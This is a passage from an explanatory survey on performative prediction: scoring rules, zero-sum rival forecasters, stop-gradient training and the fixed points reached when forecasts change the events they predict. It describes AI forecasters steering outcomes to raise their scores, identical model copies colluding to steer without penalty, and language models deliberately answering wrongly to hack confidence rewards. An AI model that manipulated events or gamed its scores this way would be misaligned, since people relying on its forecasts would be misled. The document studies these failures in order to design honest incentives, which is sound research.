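Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If the reader always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule for a single forecaster guarantees that the reader takes the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the asker can use it without saying which outcomes are good. The theorem assumes a deterministic choice, a symmetric rule and a single forecaster, and researchers have found a way around the problem by dropping each of these conditions.

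### Random choices and payment by results

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies markets in which experts earn money for improving one another's forecasts. It replaces the deterministic choice with one made partly at random, because a deterministic choice can reward dishonest reports. For example, a manager might plan to hire whichever of two developers the market considers more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently puts the chances at 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has an incentive to push B's figure below 70% so that the manager hires A, even though B is the better choice.

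Their remedy is to choose at random, with known probabilities, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager hires A with probability d and B with probability 1 − d, the expert's expected score is

d × (score for A)/d + (1 − d) × (score for B)/(1 − d) = score for A + score for B.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by reporting honestly on both developers. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) applies this type of scoring to simulated learning agents, which pool their information to help the market choose good actions.

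Chen and colleagues prove that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. In the intensive care example, the unit would have to withhold extra care from some patients at random. If it did so for 1% of 1,000 patients, about seven more of them would die. A smaller probability would cause fewer deaths but make the payments more extreme, since the unit must multiply the score by 100 for an action that had a 1% chance and by a million for one that had a one-in-a-million chance. The payer's possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking terrible actions, may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and would need huge amounts of training data to cover very rare actions.

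Oesterheld and Conitzer dropped symmetry in 2020. As Hudson summarizes their approach, the expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how much the decision maker values the result. If the hospital pays for each survivor, the expert recommends extra care, because it raises the chance of survival from 10% to 80%. This works well when the goal is as simple as survival. For most decisions, the decision maker would have to put a value on every possible outcome, which symmetric rules avoid. Hudson also objects that an outcome could change what the decision maker values or is able to report, and that this approach gives up the value of the forecasts themselves.

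### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and the deterministic choice but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own ordinary score minus the average score of the others:

score of i = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over all other forecasters j.

Here s is a symmetric, strictly proper rule, pᵢ is i's forecast for the action the reader takes, and q is the true probability under that action. The scores always add up to zero. Hudson's general formula allows an extra term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, but this doesn't change i's incentives.

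The quadratic rule shows why influence no longer pays. A forecaster's expected score is 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)² − 2(p − q)², and the middle term, the reward for predictable events, is the same for both rivals. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the first forecaster with

2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)².

Each forecaster's score depends only on which forecast is closer to the truth. If both forecasters in the intensive care example are honest, each scores zero whether or not the unit provides the extra care, so neither has a reason to influence the decision.

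In Hudson's main theorem, a reader judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, then takes the action that looks best. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own, the reader takes the action that is actually best and all forecasters report honestly about it. The proof first shows that every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two forecasters, this holds because either can guarantee zero by copying the other.

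The proof then covers two ways forecasts could mislead the reader. If a forecaster makes a bad action look so good that the reader takes it, a rival can tell the truth about that action without changing the reader's choice, and earns a positive score. If a forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is, a rival can tell the truth about it, and the reader then takes it. The rival again earns a positive score, so neither situation is an equilibrium. In the hospital, a forecaster who claims a 95% risk with extra care loses 1.125 points to a rival who truthfully says 20%.

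Forecasters have no incentive to lie about actions the reader does not take, but their incentive to be honest about them is limited. A reader who wants honest forecasts for all actions could, whenever the forecasters disagree about an action, choose that action. In theory, this makes honesty about everything the only equilibrium, but in practice slight random differences between forecasts would make the reader's choice almost arbitrary. Randomising among acceptable actions is safer. With rival forecasters, the reader can give disastrous actions a probability of zero, which Chen and colleagues' scheme does not allow.

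### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one of the hospital's two forecasters knows nothing and always announces 50%, which earns 0.5 under the quadratic rule whatever happens. The informed forecaster's score is its quadratic score minus 0.5. The informed forecaster therefore earns 0.32 if the unit withholds the extra care and 0.18 if it provides it, so the original incentive returns in full. If the unit averages the two forecasts, the informed forecaster can announce a 100% risk if the unit provides extra care and an honest 90% if it doesn't. The averages are 75% and 70%, so the unit withholds the care.

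Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but they could also submit the same dishonest forecast. Identical forecasts always earn zero, whether true or false. Normally, either forecaster could gain by reporting honestly when the other does not, but that incentive disappears if the copies coordinate, or if each expects the other to report whatever it reports itself. Two copies that both favoured a particular outcome could therefore steer towards it without losing any points. Hudson's theorem excludes this by assuming that forecasters care only about their scores and take their rivals' reports as given.

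A reader who receives conflicting forecasts may not want to rely only on the most favourable one. Hudson proves that averaging also works with two forecasters, provided the reader's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With three or more, all of them might understate how good the best action is, by so much that no single forecaster could raise the average enough to change the decision. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) shows that averaging still works for larger groups if forecasters can cooperate, because the others can then act together to profit from any one forecaster's lie. Following one forecaster chosen at random also works.

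Finally, the list of actions must be detailed enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders. A detailed list may be very long, but Hudson shows that the reader can search it by repeatedly halving it, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule must have the zero-sum form given above if it rewards honesty about whichever action the reader takes and leads to the best action for any preferences the reader might have. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers would have to build them in. That conclusion applies to systems that maximise a score through their effect on decisions. A system that never learned to use its influence could be honest without such a rule.

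### Experiments with trained models

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities. The simulated reader had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to take actions with higher predicted value. Hudson trained the models on the logarithmic score and let the training algorithm account for how each forecast changed the reader's choice, so training directly rewarded manipulation.

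The first experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of zero-sum training. In one, a model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, which then competed with each other.

Under ordinary training, forecasts for the chosen actions became the most accurate of all, because the models steered the reader towards actions that were easy to predict. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at about the same time as the value the reader got from the decisions stopped rising. Under both versions of zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the reader's results kept improving, and the advantage over ordinary training was statistically significant.

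Manipulation also reinforced itself during ordinary training. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more the model gained by keeping the reader away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

In the second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the forecast's influence on the reader from the training calculation. The two methods are almost the same, because a change in the reader's choice affects both copies' scores equally and cancels out. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and led to more accurate forecasts and better decisions. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the influence but not over competition between identical copies. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the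 more accurate version gains when the reader takes the disputed action, which frees training that has become stuck.

The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two forecasters, averaged forecasts, or models first trained on historical data. They are good evidence that zero-sum training can remove manipulation that training itself produced. They are weaker evidence about a system that reasons about its audience, has information its rival lacks, or recognises that its rival is a copy.

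### Two rivals and one fixed point

Zero-sum scoring can also help when the asker wants a single public forecast and doesn't ask about actions. As an illustration, suppose two rivals announce p* + d₁ and p* + d₂, where p* is the fixed point, and the audience responds with slope a to the average of the two forecasts. The true probability is then q = p* + a(d₁ + d₂)/2. Under the zero-sum quadratic rule, the first rival's expected score is

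2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)² = 2(1 − a)(d₂² − d₁²).

If a is below 1, the first rival does best with d₁ = 0 whatever the second announces, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both. If a is above 1, each rival gains by moving as far from the fixed point as possible.

With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3, a single forecaster gains 0.018 points by announcing 0.85 instead of 0.7. A forecaster who does this against an honest rival loses 0.0315 points. Competition makes the fixed point the best report, even though both rivals know they can influence the event.

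The result doesn't depend on a straight-line response. If the rivals report p₁ and p₂, and f is any response to their average m, the first rival's expected score is 4(p₂ − p₁)(m − f(m)). If f is continuous and has only one fixed point, p*, then f(m) is above m when m is below p* and below m when m is above p*. A rival who announces p* therefore outscores one who announces anything else, so the only equilibrium is for both to announce p*. Under these conditions, uniqueness establishes the first step of the uniqueness argument.

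But the incentive can be very weak. With a slope of 0.97, a forecaster who moves ten percentage points away from the fixed point loses only 0.0006 points to an honest rival. A forecaster with even a slight interest in the outcome might accept that loss.

With several fixed points, the outcome depends on details of the response that have nothing to do with what is good for the bank. In the bank-run example, it is an equilibrium for both rivals to announce 0.1, but not for both to announce 0.9. If both announce 0.9, one can switch to 0, which lowers the average to 0.45 and the probability of a run to 0.41. That is closer to 0 than to 0.9, so the rival who switched wins. If the middle fixed point were 0.4 instead of 0.6, 0.9 would be an equilibrium and 0.1 would not, so the rivals would settle on 0.9.

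The asker can avoid the dependence on slopes by publishing only the first rival's forecast and keeping the second's secret until the outcome is known. If the second rival sees p₁ before answering and knows the response, it can report the true probability, f(p₁). The first rival's expected score is then −2(p₁ − f(p₁))², which has its maximum, zero, at every fixed point, however steep the response. In the bank example, the first rival would announce 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, all of which earn the same expected score.

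## Training methods that end at fixed points

Competition between forecasters encourages honesty by changing the reward, but a single forecaster under an ordinary scoring rule can also end up honest if its training ignores the forecast's effect on the event. Such methods hold the event's probability at its current value, q = f(p), while they improve the forecast p, and then recompute q from the new forecast. Retraining is one example, since each round treats the latest data as given. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system trained this way does not choose a fixed point in pursuit of any goal. The one it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting forecast.

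### Two gradients

Gradient training changes p in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. That direction depends on whether the calculation treats q as a constant. For a yes-or-no event, where g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, the two gradients are

with q held constant: g′(p)(f(p) − p)

with q moving as p moves: g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The longer expression is the rate of change of the score from the earlier analysis of best reports. The shorter one keeps the reward for accuracy and drops the reward for influence. Researchers call it a stop-gradient, after the instruction that makes machine-learning software treat a quantity as constant when computing derivatives. If g′(p) is positive, as it is for the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the stop-gradient is zero only where f(p) = p.

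Suppose the probability of an event depends linearly on the forecast p, with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point at 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, the stop-gradient is 2.8(0.7 − p), which is zero at the fixed point. The full gradient is 1.6(0.85 − p), which is zero at 0.85.

| Forecast | Stop-gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.08 |
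| 0.85 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.56 | −0.08 |

At 0.5 the forecaster's score is the same whether or not the event happens, so the two gradients agree. Between 0.7 and 0.85 they point in opposite directions. If two learners start at 0.5 and move by a tenth of their gradient at each step, both move to 0.556 on the first step. After twenty steps, the learner that follows the stop-gradient is at 0.700, and the other is at 0.839 and still moving toward 0.85.

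A trainer can follow the stop-gradient without knowing f. Suppose the system announces 0.7, the trainer waits for the outcome, and the software differentiates the score for that outcome. The gradient is +1.2 if the event happens and −2.8 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, these cancel on average. The calculation omits the forecast's effect on the event because the outcome is already recorded as "yes" or "no".

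Policy gradient methods follow the full gradient instead, so they lead to the best-scoring report. This distinction matters for language models because the way a model gives its forecast affects which method trainers use. If the forecast is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", a trainer can differentiate the score directly. If the model writes "85%" at the end of a passage of reasoning, the score is not a smooth function of the text, so trainers generally use reinforcement learning.

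Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a way to keep the stop-gradient in such cases, based on decoupled approval, a method Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. To apply it to forecasts, the trainer would draw two forecasts independently from the same model, publish one, and score and reinforce only the other. The scored forecast would not affect the event, so exaggerating it would bring no gain.

### What the convergence results assume

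Oesterheld and colleagues prove only a local result for repeated gradient steps. A forecaster that starts close enough to a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 will converge to it if the steps are small, the scoring rule is smooth and the audience's reaction near that point is weak enough. Under the quadratic rule, "weak enough" means that the slope of f there is between -1 and 1. The proof also assumes that the forecaster can compute f(p) exactly. A trainer who sees only individual outcomes gets a noisy gradient that is correct on average, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning may then fail to converge.

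The result on regret doesn't require the forecasts to converge. It compares the forecaster with an adviser who sees each forecast before the outcome, knows how the audience will react, and is scored on the same outcome. The adviser's best report is f(p), the true probability once the forecaster has announced p. Regret is the total by which the adviser outscores the forecaster. Under the quadratic rule, it grows on average by 2(p − f(p))² per question.

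In the running example, a forecaster that always announces 0.85 makes the true probability 0.745, so it scores 0.022 points less per question than the adviser. Over 1,000 questions, its regret is about 22 points, even though it scores 18 points more than a forecaster that always announces 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, a continuous response and scores with bounded variance. The logarithmic rule meets the last condition if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1.

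The result depends on the definition of regret. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) score the comparison forecast on the outcomes that forecast would have caused. By that measure, the honest forecaster's regret is 0.018 points per question, and the forecaster that announces 0.85 has none. Measuring regret against an adviser who happened to call every outcome correctly with full confidence would also favour exaggeration. That adviser always scores 1 under the quadratic rule, so reducing regret would mean raising one's own score.

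A forecaster can also steer and still have no regret, by announcing whichever of the bank's three fixed points it prefers or even alternating between them. A trainer can use the theorem to recognise accurate forecasts, but it includes no method for producing them.

In a prediction market, traders can be honest because each has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market where each trader submits one forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and the audience responds to that average. A trader with weight w has only w times the influence of a lone forecaster. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who reports p in equilibrium is therefore wrong by at most w × |slope| × |p − 1/2|. The table shows equilibria for equal traders in the running example.

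| Traders | Published forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.716 |
| 10 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

Oesterheld and colleagues do not show that an equilibrium always exists. The model assumes that all traders know the response function, forecast once and at the same time, and care only about their scores. All the traders must also be small. If one trader holds half the capital and many tiny ones hold the rest, the large trader announces about 0.745 and the small ones about 0.708, the true probability. The market publishes 0.726. Readers would do better to follow the small traders, but if everyone did, those traders' forecasts would affect the event instead. A hundred small traders run by one AI system that maximises their combined score would behave like a single large trader.

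### What training on past events leaves open

In these results, training rewards accuracy on events that the forecasts have influenced. Most forecasting systems instead learn from past events, which new forecasts cannot change. Rubi and Johannes's central argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is that such training cannot determine whether a system will take its own influence into account, because systems that differ on this point give the same answers on the training data.

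The bank that any newspaper mention would endanger shows how far apart their answers can be later. Its probability of failure is 0.05 if nobody publishes a forecast and 0.72 + 0.2p if the newspaper publishes p. Three systems with the same perfect record on past bank failures could respond as follows:

- A system that predicts what would happen without its forecast announces 0.05, and the probability becomes 0.73.
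- A system that truthfully reports what it expects after publication announces 0.9, and the probability becomes 0.9.
- A system that maximises its expected score announces 1, and the probability becomes 0.92.

Only the system that outputs 0.9 satisfies the first step of the uniqueness argument, and a developer could not tell from any amount of historical data which of the three systems they had trained.

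Rubi and Johannes offer one reason to expect truthful reports. Both a truthful system and a score maximiser have to estimate probabilities, but the maximiser must also work out what to announce. That extra work doesn't improve its score on historical data, so training may favour the simpler system. The argument is reasonable, but it is even stronger for a system that ignores its own influence, because finding a number that stays correct after publication also takes extra work that doesn't improve the score on past events. If simplicity determines which system training produces, the newspaper may well publish 0.05.

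They call a system "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world, and consider this the safest kind. But they think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training process that would make it more likely. Even a consequence-blind system could arrive at a fixed point. It might know that a forecaster will publish an answer, but not recognise that it is that forecaster. It could then predict what the forecaster will say and keep reasoning until the forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. Nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would reach, although it would not have chosen one to serve a goal.

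Hudson lists generalisation from historical data as one of four routes to steering that need no gradient through f. A model may also search over candidate forecasts and compare their expected scores before it answers, because it was designed to or because it learned to. A language model that reasons at length before forecasting could do this in ordinary words. Developers may also create powerful models without gradient updates. Finally, selection may favour forecasters that steer. If two firms serve separate audiences and customers move to the firm with the better average score, the firm that announces 0.85 will eventually drive out the one that announces 0.7, even if both trained their models with stop-gradients.

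### Myopia and selection

A forecaster is myopic here if it ignores how its answer to one question affects its scores on others. The forecaster that announces 0.85 instead of 0.7 is myopic, so myopia doesn't guarantee honesty. But a forecaster that isn't myopic can gain much more from misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport of ten percentage points lowers its expected score on today's question by 0.02. If the misreport also moves the probability in tomorrow's question from 0.7 to 0.9, an accurate answer tomorrow has an expected score of 0.82 instead of 0.58.

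Rubi and Johannes note that a system could be non-myopic in different ways. One that maximises its total score would favour a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one that minimises its total error would favour few questions or none. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic forecasters, but say we cannot verify this with current methods. Myopia could also fail if a system reasons that its past and future copies will choose as it does. It might then accept a lower score on one question, expecting the copies to do the same on theirs.

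*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally how a seemingly small change to training can remove myopia. It used simple tests in which a learner can do better either by predicting well or by changing the data it will face later. In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its prediction for one exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

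Ordinary gradient training passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. The error measure and the gradient were unchanged, and the only difference was the selection between learners, which favoured those whose earlier predictions had made their current task easier.

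The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate, even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is receiving the benefit when selection takes place.

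Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without selection between learners, and the agents in those runs cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly repeats its previous action, so when it cooperates, it also tends to receive the reward for having cooperated before. It then attributes that reward to its current action when it updates its estimates.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any later benefit from its actions went to another learner. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

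The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. This faster change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence on readers.

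The experiments used very small models in environments designed to create this incentive, so they give no estimate of how often it arises elsewhere. But they show that a stop-gradient in the training step is not enough to establish the first premise. A developer who publishes forecasts from several versions of a system, compares their scores and keeps the best version also selects for influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by keeping the consequences of published predictions out of both training and selection.

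### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model forecasters learn to exploit their influence on outside events. The closest evidence concerns an event a model controls directly, namely whether its own answer is correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies models that give an answer and state their confidence in it. Some rewards lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate. The paper calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows experimentally that it can arise on practical datasets.

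The arithmetic is the same as for a forecaster that prefers predictable events. Suppose a model's best guess is right 70% of the time and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The model gets an average reward of −0.21 if it gives its best guess with a confidence of 0.7, but it gets 0, the highest possible reward, if it gives a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Both confidences are accurate, so both answers would pass a calibration check.

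*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy by Damani and colleagues at MIT, who add one point to the Brier reward for a correct answer. A model that answers correctly with probability c, and reports c as its confidence, then earns c² on average. The best guess in the example earns 0.49, and a deliberate error still earns 0. The same bonus does not work with the logarithmic score, because a model whose best guess is right less than about 65% of the time still scores higher by giving an answer it knows to be wrong.

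This remedy works because the trainer knows that correct answers are better than wrong ones. To use it for a question about an election or a bank run, the person asking would have to add a bonus for the preferred outcome, which would give the forecaster a stake in the event.

In another experiment, *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026) tested whether language models can use an explanation of how markets reinforce themselves. The explanation helped Gemini broadly, helped GPT-5 only when it saw a longer price history, and gave Claude small and inconsistent gains. In one set of conditions with the explanation, the models predicted the direction of prices correctly 49% to 61% of the time. A model must understand this kind of feedback to steer outcomes deliberately, but these models' forecasts did not move prices, so they had no way to exploit it.

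Researchers could easily test whether a model's forecasts settle at the fixed point or at the best-scoring report. They would publish the forecasts to a simulated audience with a known response and keep training the model on the outcomes. Comparing a model trained with direct gradients to one trained with policy gradients would show whether the theoretical difference between the methods appears in practice.

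### When training has only one place to end

Suppose training follows the stop-gradient in steps small enough not to overshoot. For the bank with three fixed points, the starting forecast determines where training ends, as it does with retraining. If the developer picks it uniformly at random from the whole range, training has a 60% chance of ending at 0.1 and a 40% chance of ending at 0.9. A developer who wanted one of these outcomes could get it by choosing the starting forecast, and the finished system's forecasts would still be perfectly accurate.

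If a yes-or-no question has a continuous response with only one fixed point, the stop-gradient always points towards it. Training therefore reaches it from any starting forecast, even if the response's slope exceeds 1 in places. With three or more outcomes, a unique fixed point can still repel nearby forecasts, so convergence has to be shown separately. Where convergence holds, two developers who start from different forecasts will publish the same final forecast, and neither can influence the event by choosing where to start.

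## What a forecaster can still choose when each question has one fixed point

A forecaster that reports only fixed points can still have choices to make when every question it answers has exactly one. Forecasters often decide some of the wording, the timing and which other forecasts are published. The uniqueness argument is that such a forecaster has nothing to choose, which would be true if someone else had already settled everything except the number.

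### Two banks

Suppose two banks have lent each other so much money that depositors at each one watch only the other's published risk. If the newspaper publishes p for bank A and q for bank B, a run on A has probability f(q) and a run on B has probability f(p), where f is the bank-run function with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Once the forecast for B is published, the question about A has only one fixed point, f(q), because A's depositors ignore the forecast for A. If B's published risk is 0.5, the only correct forecast for A is 0.476. The question about B works the same way. For each question, the response has a slope of zero, well below the limit of 1 that guarantees a single fixed point.

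If a newspaper publishes both forecasts, they are correct only if p = f(q) and q = f(p). Three pairs meet this condition: (0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9). Both banks will probably survive if the newspaper publishes the first pair and probably fail if it publishes the last, and it can choose either. If it publishes the forecasts one at a time, it makes the whole choice with the first. For example, if it publishes 0.9 for B on Monday, the only correct forecast for A on Tuesday is 0.9, which in turn makes Monday's forecast correct. An auditor who examined each question separately would find only one correct forecast for it.

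Uniqueness therefore has to hold for the whole set of forecasts that influence one another. Banach's theorem gives a sufficient condition. The set has exactly one joint fixed point if, for each event, the sizes of its slopes with respect to every published forecast, including its own, always add up to less than 1. In the two-bank example, the totals reach 1.245. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of questions grows. With 100 banks, a slope of only 0.011 between each pair brings the total for each bank to 1.089, although no single forecast has a noticeable effect on any bank.

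### Wording and presentation

A response function describes how an audience reacts to numbers announced in a particular way, so different wording can produce a different function. Suppose a short notice on an inside page makes the probability of a run 0.05 + 0.5p, while a front-page story about the bank's losses makes it 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.1 for the notice and 0.6 for the story, and the newspaper can honestly publish either.

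The wording of a forecast moves the fixed point more when the response to the forecast is steeper. If the outcome's probability is b + sp, where p is the forecast, there is one fixed point, b/(1 − s), whenever the slope s is below 1. If more alarming words add two percentage points to b, the fixed point rises by four points when s is 0.5 and by twenty when s is 0.9.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the arrangement of search results alone affects what people click. More than 80 people used a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results without changing the results themselves, and the study collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When advertisements or shopping boxes accompanied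 the move, the loss was 66%. These percentages don't carry over to bank runs, because depositors have savings at stake and people clicking on search results don't.

The experiment puts a lower bound on a quantity that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had defined two years earlier. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause with any action open to it:

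P = maximum over actions a of the average over people u of dist(z(u), z_a(u)).

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_a(u) is what they would do after action a, and dist measures the difference between the two. The average also covers chance variation in behaviour. A forecaster's actions include choosing a forecast's wording and placement as well as its number, so P can be large even if the number alone has no effect. Hardt and colleagues apply the definition to an earlier study of search advertising, in which the top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second slot, an increase of 21%.

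They also prove that a firm with little performative power, P, gains little from steering. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, steering improves on fitting past data by at most 4P. If the forecaster can change the outcome in at most one case in a hundred, steering lowers its expected error by at most 0.04. This bound limits the incentive to steer for the sake of accuracy, but a forecaster that wants the bank to fail cares about P itself, because P measures how much it can change the outcome.

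In their model of people who adapt to a classifier, Hardt and colleagues find that a firm's power is greatest when it can treat each person differently. A language model can do this by explaining the same probability to each reader in different words, whereas a newspaper prints one story for everyone. Hardt and colleagues also show that many firms with little power regain the power of a monopoly if they act together. Small prediction-market traders run by one AI system are in a similar position, as is one system that answers questions about a hundred linked banks.

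An institution has a similar freedom in what it discloses about its model. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) separates the model an institution uses from what it tells people about that model, and treats what it tells them as a choice that shapes their response.

### Which questions, and when

A forecaster that may decline to answer can choose between the fixed point and the baseline. The bank that any mention endangers has a 0.05 probability of failure if the forecaster stays silent and a 0.9 probability if it publishes the only honest forecast. The forecaster can choose between these probabilities without publishing anything false.

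The forecaster can also choose when to publish. A warning on Friday evening, unlike the same warning on Monday morning, gives the regulator a weekend to arrange support before the branches open. Each publication time has its own response function, and even if each function has only one fixed point, those points can be far apart.

Rubi and Johannes describe why a forecaster might exploit the order of questions. It could aim to be accurate at the time it makes a forecast, or to have a record that looks accurate once the outcome is known. The second aim gives it a reason to make its earlier forecasts come true. If it has already published 0.9 for bank B, it can make that forecast come true by publishing 0.9 for bank A. Training on past events can't distinguish between the two kinds of forecaster.

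### An audience that remembers

Early forecasts can also change how people respond to later ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this kind of memory to the theory of retraining. If d is the current distribution of data and the institution deploys the model θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

The original framework is the special case in which Tr does not depend on d. A stable pair is a distribution and a model such that using the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model has a lower loss on that distribution.

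Convergence is harder when the environment has memory, meaning that the next distribution depends on the current distribution as well as on the model. Let ε limit the strength of this dependence. For a loss that is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, retraining is guaranteed to converge to a unique stable pair of distribution and model if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Without memory, the condition is ε < γ/β. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared error, for which β = γ, and an outcome equal to 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast). Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by 2ε, so at ε = 0.6 the gap grows by 20% a round, even though 0.6 is below the memoryless limit of 1.

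Memory also lets a small choice have large effects later. Suppose the newspaper publishes each morning the probability of unusually heavy withdrawals that day, and depositors act on the previous day's figure. If yesterday's figure was p, today's probability is f(p), where f is the same bank-run function as before. Today's forecast does not affect today's withdrawals, so f(p) is the only fixed point.

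Suppose today's true probability is 0.59. If the newspaper publishes 0.59 and stays honest, its figures fall through 0.588 and 0.585 to about 0.12 after three weeks. If it publishes 0.61 today and is honest every day after, the figures climb to about 0.87 over the same period. The single misstatement lowers its expected quadratic score by 0.0008 points. A newspaper that never misstates a figure could get the same result by wording one day's report more alarmingly, and each day's forecast would still be the only correct one for that day.

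*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* allows the data to depend on past models in any way. It calls a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence led to. In the long run, both of the newspaper's histories meet this standard, so it doesn't distinguish the history in which the newspaper steered from the one in which it didn't.

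The timing of announcements may matter less. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of credit applicants: one reacted to the lender's current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round. The difference was 2.09% when the lender waited three rounds for every group to catch up.

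### How trust adds fixed points

Whether a question has one fixed point depends on how people respond to the forecaster, and that can change while the question stays the same. Suppose a share t of depositors believe the newspaper and the rest ignore it. Let the probability of a run be a weighted average of the baseline, 0.05, and the bank-run function:

(1 − t) × 0.05 + t × f(p).

The steepest slope is 1.245t, so below about 80% trust the slope stays under 1 and there can be only one fixed point. In this example, the fixed point remains unique at somewhat higher levels of trust. At 95% trust, the only fixed point is about 0.10. Raising trust to 98% for the same bank gives three fixed points, at about 0.10, 0.66 and 0.84.

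People usually trust a forecaster more as its record improves, and if they then react more strongly to its forecasts, a question that had one fixed point can come to have more. Anyone who certifies that a question has only one would have to repeat the check as the forecaster's reputation improves, because a check made while few people read the forecasts would be weak evidence about a system that everyone consults.

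### Private information and public signals

In economic models of currency attacks, what speculators know can determine whether there is one possible outcome or several. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, consider speculators who can bet against a currency with a fixed exchange rate. If the economy is very weak, the government abandons the rate whatever the speculators do. If it is very strong, an attack cannot be profitable. In between, an attack succeeds if enough speculators join, so when everyone knows the exact state of the economy, both a general attack and no attack are equilibria.

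Morris and Shin then give each speculator a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. Only one equilibrium remains, in which the government abandons the rate whenever the economy is below a certain threshold. As the errors in the estimates shrink towards zero, the threshold approaches the point where a speculator would gain twice the cost of attacking if the currency fell. A speculator at the threshold thinks an attack is equally likely to succeed or fail, and so expects to break even.

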